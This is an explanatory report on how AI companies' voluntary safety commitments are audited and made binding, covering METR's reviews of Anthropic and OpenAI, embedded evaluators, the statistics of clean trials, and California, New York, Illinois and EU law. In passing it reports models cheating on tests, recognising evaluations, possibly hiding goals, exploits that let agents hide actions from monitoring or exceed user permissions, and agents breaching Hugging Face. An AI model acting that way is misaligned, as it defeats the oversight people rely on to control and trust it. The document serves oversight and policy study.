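In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' compliance with the eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered from 2023. They used a detailed rubric and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

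A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that scored zero for securing its weights may still have protected them, since firms have decent reasons to keep security arrangements private. The method therefore favors companies that publish a lot. It is still a fair test of commitments meant to reassure the public, because safeguards can't do that if nobody outside the company can confirm them.

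The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the one to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve published frameworks and scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most firms could improve a great deal without inventing anything. These scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them.

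The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies on safety. For the December 2025 edition, staff collected information on 35 indicators for eight companies, partly through a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts gave the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. The grades depend on the panel's opinion of what good safety looks like, so a low grade doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. Engineers may still find the grades useful when choosing between job offers, and employers compete hard to hire them.

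### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It adds a second set of voluntary promises on top of the companies' own frameworks, and it deals mainly with who should check the safeguards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

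1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

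On paper, this includes more of the elements of enforcement than the 2023 commitments did, because it assigns particular people to find faults and particular directors to get them fixed. But the company itself still has to impose any consequence. If an auditor found that the monitoring missed half of a model's attempts to leave its sandbox, the directors would receive the report and have to ensure that managers repaired the monitoring, but the signatories did not promise to hold back the model until then.

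The National Law Review points out that the accord creates no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications or independence. The companies can choose and pay their own auditors, and they don't have to publish the results, so the public might never learn what the audits find. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and that "over time" it might make sense to put them into law.

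On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It said this work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same week, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

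A developer that has made several overlapping promises can ask the public to judge it by the one that is easiest to meet. Critics instead compared the agreements with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such arrangements yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought that OpenAI had plausibly met the accord but not Altman's pledge, which the company didn't mention in its announcement.

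The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and that the White House announced what they had agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A missed deadline will be easy to spot, at least if the companies announce their appointments, but the White House statement set no penalty for missing one.

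## What outside audits can and cannot establish

Every company that signed the White House accord is due to hire an external auditor by the end of December, but people use "audit" for at least five different jobs. An auditor who does one well may learn little that bears on the others.

| Kind of audit | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model, preferably with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible |
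| Procedural review | Did the company take the steps it promised? | Dated records, and staff who can explain them |
| Substantive review | Is the company right about the risk? | The full risk assessment and the evidence behind it |
| Embedded evaluation | How do the company's systems and safeguards work from day to day? | Continuing access to internal tools, documents and staff, much like an employee's |
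| Incident investigation | What went wrong, and why? | Logs, the models involved and the people who ran them |

Model testing has the longest record. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether it or slightly stronger models might escape human control. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, so METR relied partly on OpenAI's word even for a test it ran itself.

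Anthropic's annual compliance check is a procedural review. This kind of audit probably takes the least technical skill, since it mostly involves comparing dated documents with a list of promises.

A substantive review is harder, because the reviewer has to judge whether the company has assessed the risk correctly. METR attempted this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission or oversight, but couldn't make them very robust. METR expected the risk to grow within months. The Hugging Face breach that summer was close to the event METR had described, though not quite the same, which suggests that the warning was a good one.

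Embedded evaluation lets an assessor look for problems that the company hasn't written about. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried it at OpenAI.

An incident investigator doesn't have to guess whether a danger is real, because it has already happened, but the investigation covers one event and starts after the damage. METR's *Featured Research* lists a brief investigation, dated 26 August 2026, of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved, reasoned and collaborated. A month later METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

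### What makes an audit informative

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that the company didn't write. AI auditors mostly lack such a standard, and have to decide for themselves what counts as the "strong argument" that Anthropic's policy recommends. METR has built its own scale. It uses the scale to rate each major claim in a risk report on whether the company gives enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it leads METR to disagree significantly with the main conclusion. The scale makes METR's disagreements easy to follow, but it doesn't settle how small a "very low" risk has to be.

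Access matters just as much, because a reviewer who sees only the company's own report can check its logic but not its facts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the five passages it had cut from the public version and a draft of its internal critique. It also answered more than two dozen questions, which gave METR information that was missing from the public report. Some answers reassured METR enough to drop or downgrade an objection, while others revealed new problems. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, although Anthropic had people do a basic check of those. There were also flaws in the method of a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly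 reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

An auditor also needs financial independence from the company it reviews and some safeguard against being hand-picked by it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. A developer that disliked a review could still give METR less access next time. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

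Auditors' future jobs at the companies they assess are harder to regulate than their fees. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California needs stronger evaluation and assessment to check companies' claims. According to its list of contributors, one of its thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how few people have the expertise to do such assessments, and how many of them might one day want to work for a company they assess. They are not evidence that the report is biased.

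The auditor must also be free to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 but didn't. Even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because they can't tell whether other reviews were blocked. METR had a partial safeguard for one of these reviews, because Anthropic let it say publicly that the work was under way, and people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

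A bad finding should have consequences. Outside reviews of risk reports have so far led mainly to corrections in the reports. The reviewers can't delay a model's release, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to change a decision when a reviewer disagrees.

Because audits differ so much on these conditions, the public learns little from hearing only that an outside audit took place. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a grading system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels reflect how much confidence an audit justifies. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that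 could withstand deliberate deception, so that governments could rely on the result in a treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The upper levels allow for the possibility that a company might lie. Most current audits don't, since the company supplies the documents and the auditor has few ways to find out what is missing. This may be reasonable with a cooperative developer, but it would be a poor basis for trusting one with something to hide.

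### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. But version 3.4 of its policy has fairly detailed rules on who may do the work. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of a team that would not qualify is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on working with it and similar companies, so a firm that earned 80% of its income that way might still qualify.

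The tests for conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone at Anthropic.

Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do. Management has already approved it by the time they start. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so a comment could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report and still be on time. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

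Thirty days also looks optimistic. METR officially began reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on 6 March and published the result nine weeks later, on 8 May. In the meantime Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, its most capable model. METR's review expressly did not cover that model, so it gave readers an independent opinion only on the model's predecessor.

Reviewers must comment on whether the information is adequate, how strong the reasoning is, any disagreements, and ways to reduce the risk. They must also assess Anthropic's redactions, including whether the redactions hide anything relevant to a disagreement. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

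Anthropic must commission such a review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research. The April analysis of Mythos Preview would not have met these conditions, however much Anthropic had redacted, because the company had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

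This rule doesn't require an outside check in the case where one would be most useful, when Anthropic has wrongly concluded that a model is below the threshold. This gap hasn't yet kept reviewers out, because Anthropic has invited more reviews than it had to.

### What reviewers saw and disputed

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, a pilot report about sabotage, in October 2025. According to METR (2025), Anthropic showed it unredacted drafts, sample data from alignment tests and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. Several more reviews have followed. Reviewers have tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion about the risk while rejecting much of the argument for it.

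In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, and METR expected models to recognise many of them as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers.

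The review published in May dealt with automated research. Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this survey:

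- The most reassuring answer that employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five people at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.
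- The survey described the relevant abilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer. METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

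Public use provides good evidence because it involves far more people and more varied tasks than any test, but that evidence becomes available only after release. An auditor advising on whether to launch Opus 4.6 would not have had it, and nobody can collect it for a model that a company uses only internally.

In May, METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR said AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research. Six months later, METR reported something much like this happening at Anthropic.

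METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Scores on the company's own index of AI capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models behind the most recent gains were ones that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

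Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models were still below the threshold for automated research, which a doubling of progress can trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, on her reading of the report and the policy, the models appeared to have crossed it already (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

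The measurements don't settle the matter, because the confidence interval includes 2 but also values well below it. The index measures performance on tests, and people could reasonably disagree about how well it tracks progress in general. METR also collected estimates from staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Those estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had written in May that it doubted employees could answer such questions accurately.

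METR's finding has no automatic effect under Anthropic's policy. If the company had agreed with METR, its commitments to delay highly capable models might have applied. The conclusion of a well-resourced audit can differ from the company's on the policy's most important threshold, but the company's conclusion still determines what the policy requires.

Readers can't fully check METR's answer either. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that some critics want at least the US Congress to see the full report. The audit still helped, because readers now have to trust METR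 about the evidence instead of Anthropic, and METR had less to gain from a comforting answer.

No single reviewer can cover everything. METR said it lacked the expertise to compare automation across fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, published a pilot review of the previous report and is examining the weapons chapter of the August report.

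### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in October that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

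On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

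Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. The architectural details could matter because a model's architecture partly determines how much it can reason in ways that people can't read. One of Anthropic's main arguments about Opus 4.6 was that the model had limited ability to do this.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

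The new terms don't apply to everything published since the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days later but was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's check. A reader who noticed only the date might have trusted this "relatively lightweight" review as much as an embedded one.

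METR and Redwood tested embedded evaluation at OpenAI before the September pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The two had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

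A review of documents would probably have missed these flaws, since a company can't describe a weakness it hasn't noticed. But the public received only a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A longer stay would have let them do so, and OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators should allow longer work.

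Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the office space and laptops, but bank inspectors work for an authority that the bank can't send away and that can order it to change its behaviour. METR is at Anthropic because the two organisations agreed to it. Inspectors who spend years among one bank's staff can also come to see things the bank's way, and embedded evaluators may do the same. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but new evaluators would know less about the company.

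### What 300 clean trials leave open

Even a fully independent auditor with complete access cannot show by testing that a model will never fail. Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent trials in which a model could do something dangerous, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

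If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

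The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. But a company whose model is used a million times a day can't infer from 300 clean trials that it will see few failures a day. It may be able to tolerate 10,000 rude answers a day, but even one attempt to disable monitoring may be too many. To bound the expected number at one a day, the auditor would need about three million clean trials.

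The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten prompts make 300 trials, but they may provide little more information than the original ten. Attackers try one method after another until something works and then repeat it, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can achieve.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of 300 trials and always behaves well in those. The auditor can then use only the other 30 to learn how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If all 30 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is about 9.5%, or 95,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every trial, the auditor learns nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, and adding more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

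Auditors have some ways to get around this. They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as METR did with GPT-5, although a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can study records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. They can also check whether the safeguards would catch the model if it did misbehave. METR and Redwood were doing this at OpenAI, and the flaws they found existed whether or not any agent had yet tried to exploit them.

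### Auditing a judgement

No rule determined whether Mythos Preview should be withheld, so auditors can't check that decision the way they could check whether a report was late. Financial auditors have a similar problem when a bank estimates how many of its loans will go bad, because the true figure doesn't exist yet. They check the bank's data, ask whether its assumptions are reasonable, and compare its past estimates with what borrowers later repaid.

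A reviewer could examine the Mythos decision in much the same way. They could reproduce a sample of the exploits and confirm that the software's maintainers hadn't known about the flaws. They could read what the decision-makers wrote at the time, giving more weight to reasons recorded before the announcement than to those offered afterwards. To test for consistency, they could ask whether the reasons for withholding the model in April would also have justified withholding Fable 5 in June. Anthropic would presumably answer that the new classifiers made the difference, and the reviewer could then examine the tests of those classifiers.

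A reviewer could follow up on other judgements by Anthropic. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability but reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. No formula produced that judgement, but before Anthropic releases a more capable model, a reviewer could check whether it has corrected the errors.

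The policy already requires Anthropic to review some of its own decisions in this way. If the company puts a significantly riskier model into internal use between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable in light of new information. An outside reviewer with the same records could ask the same questions.

Even a thorough review may leave two defensible answers. Honest people might disagree about whether to give more weight to the defenders who could use Mythos Preview to repair their software or to the attackers who could use it to break in. A reviewer can report that the company had its facts right, considered the serious objections and reached a conclusion that a competent person could hold. This would not show that the conclusion was correct, but the review would still expose a decision that rested on a misread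 test or on reasons invented later.

In its May review, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion about Opus 4.6 on inadequate evidence, and explained which parts of the argument failed. It could do so because Anthropic had written the argument down. If a chief executive decides on a release in conversation and keeps no notes, a reviewer has only the executive's later account. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't require a written record when the company withholds a model for reasons outside the policy.

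## When the law makes a company's framework binding

A voluntary framework becomes binding when a statute requires the company to follow it. California has such a statute in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the same duty starts in Illinois a year later. The company still writes the framework and can change it, but a public official can sue the company for breaking it.

### Who writes the rules and who approves them

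In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this arrangement enforced self-regulation. Under it, each firm writes rules to suit its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's compliance staff do most of the policing, and the state punishes violations.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied a wider group of laws and sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the state steps in. A law can prescribe how firms act, for instance by requiring a filter on every chimney, or it can fix the outcome, such as how much soot may leave the chimney. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. A meat-packing plant, for example, must work out where contamination could get in, decide how to prevent it, and keep records of what it did. Coglianese and Lazer thought this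 worked best where firms differ a lot and the government can't easily measure the outcome it cares about. Frontier AI fits both conditions. The outcome is hard to measure because it is a rare catastrophe, and a clean test record is weak evidence about rare events.

Suppose instead that a law regulated the outcome by banning the release of any model that can break into well-defended systems unaided. A developer that released such a model would have broken the law however carefully it had planned. Under a management-based law, compliance depends on whether the developer followed its plan, regardless of how good the plan was or whether anyone was hurt.

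The American statutes leave out Ayres and Braithwaite's approval step, so developers publish their frameworks without an official having to accept them first. The companies' expertise explains this omission better than the agencies' workload does. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law as trusting the companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical knowledge, while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that agencies would struggle to approve so many separate rulebooks, but only about a dozen frontier frameworks exist, so the workload would be manageable.

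### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), large developers have had to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

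The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. A company could presumably meet the clause on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards.

The other duties are more specific:

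- When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
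- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable.

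Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other incidents must cause harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm seems to have been far below these thresholds, so the breach would have counted only if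 it met the conditions for deception. A company could therefore have a serious accident and reasonably conclude that SB 53 didn't require it to tell the state.

SB 53 gives more protection to employees who want to report that their company has broken its framework, because the breach is now illegal and not just against company policy. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a breach to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

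### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a company now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

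Much of the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is identical to California's, with some important differences. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding, though it could under the clause in Anthropic's policy that critics tried to apply to Mythos Preview.

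New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office doesn't assess the model.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The disclosure requirement starts in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in January 2028.

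The Illinois audit is procedural: the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and describes any material departures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power. This assessment could be the most revealing part of the audit, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls".

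Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access to the report, but even then the company may redact it.

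Anthropic already commissions an annual review, but it doesn't have to publish the review and can ignore it without penalty. The Illinois audit fills both gaps, and skipping it is itself a violation. A bad result carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the Attorney General a dated, signed account of how the company broke its framework, which is evidence that outsiders usually lack.

California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and CIO Dive reports that he signed AB 1405 the same day. SB 813 directs a state agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating independent organisations that assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and imposes duties on anyone who offers AI audits, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant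 AI and Privacy Developments*. In that summary, the duties fall on the agency and the auditors. Developers could benefit if a registered auditor's approval carries more weight than an unvetted firm's. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.

Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, and the federal approach remains mostly voluntary, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains.

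### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union goes further than the American states. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026.

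A separate Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. This approach is still largely management-based, because the company sets and applies the criteria. But the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and request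 that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses. None of the state laws gives officials comparable power over a model.

| Law | Starts | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with more detail; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
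| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Publish a framework, follow it and commission a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Anthropic's second framework

To meet these duties, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework is separate from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and, unlike that policy, covers cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. It also covers weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers according to their abilities in each area.

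The Mythos footnote covers only the voluntary policy, so it can be true even if the Frontier Compliance Framework required safeguards that weren't ready. It can also be true if no law or framework required anything. To tell which was the case, a reader would need to know which cyber tier Anthropic assigned to the model, what safeguards that tier required for a general release, and whether Anthropic had them in April.

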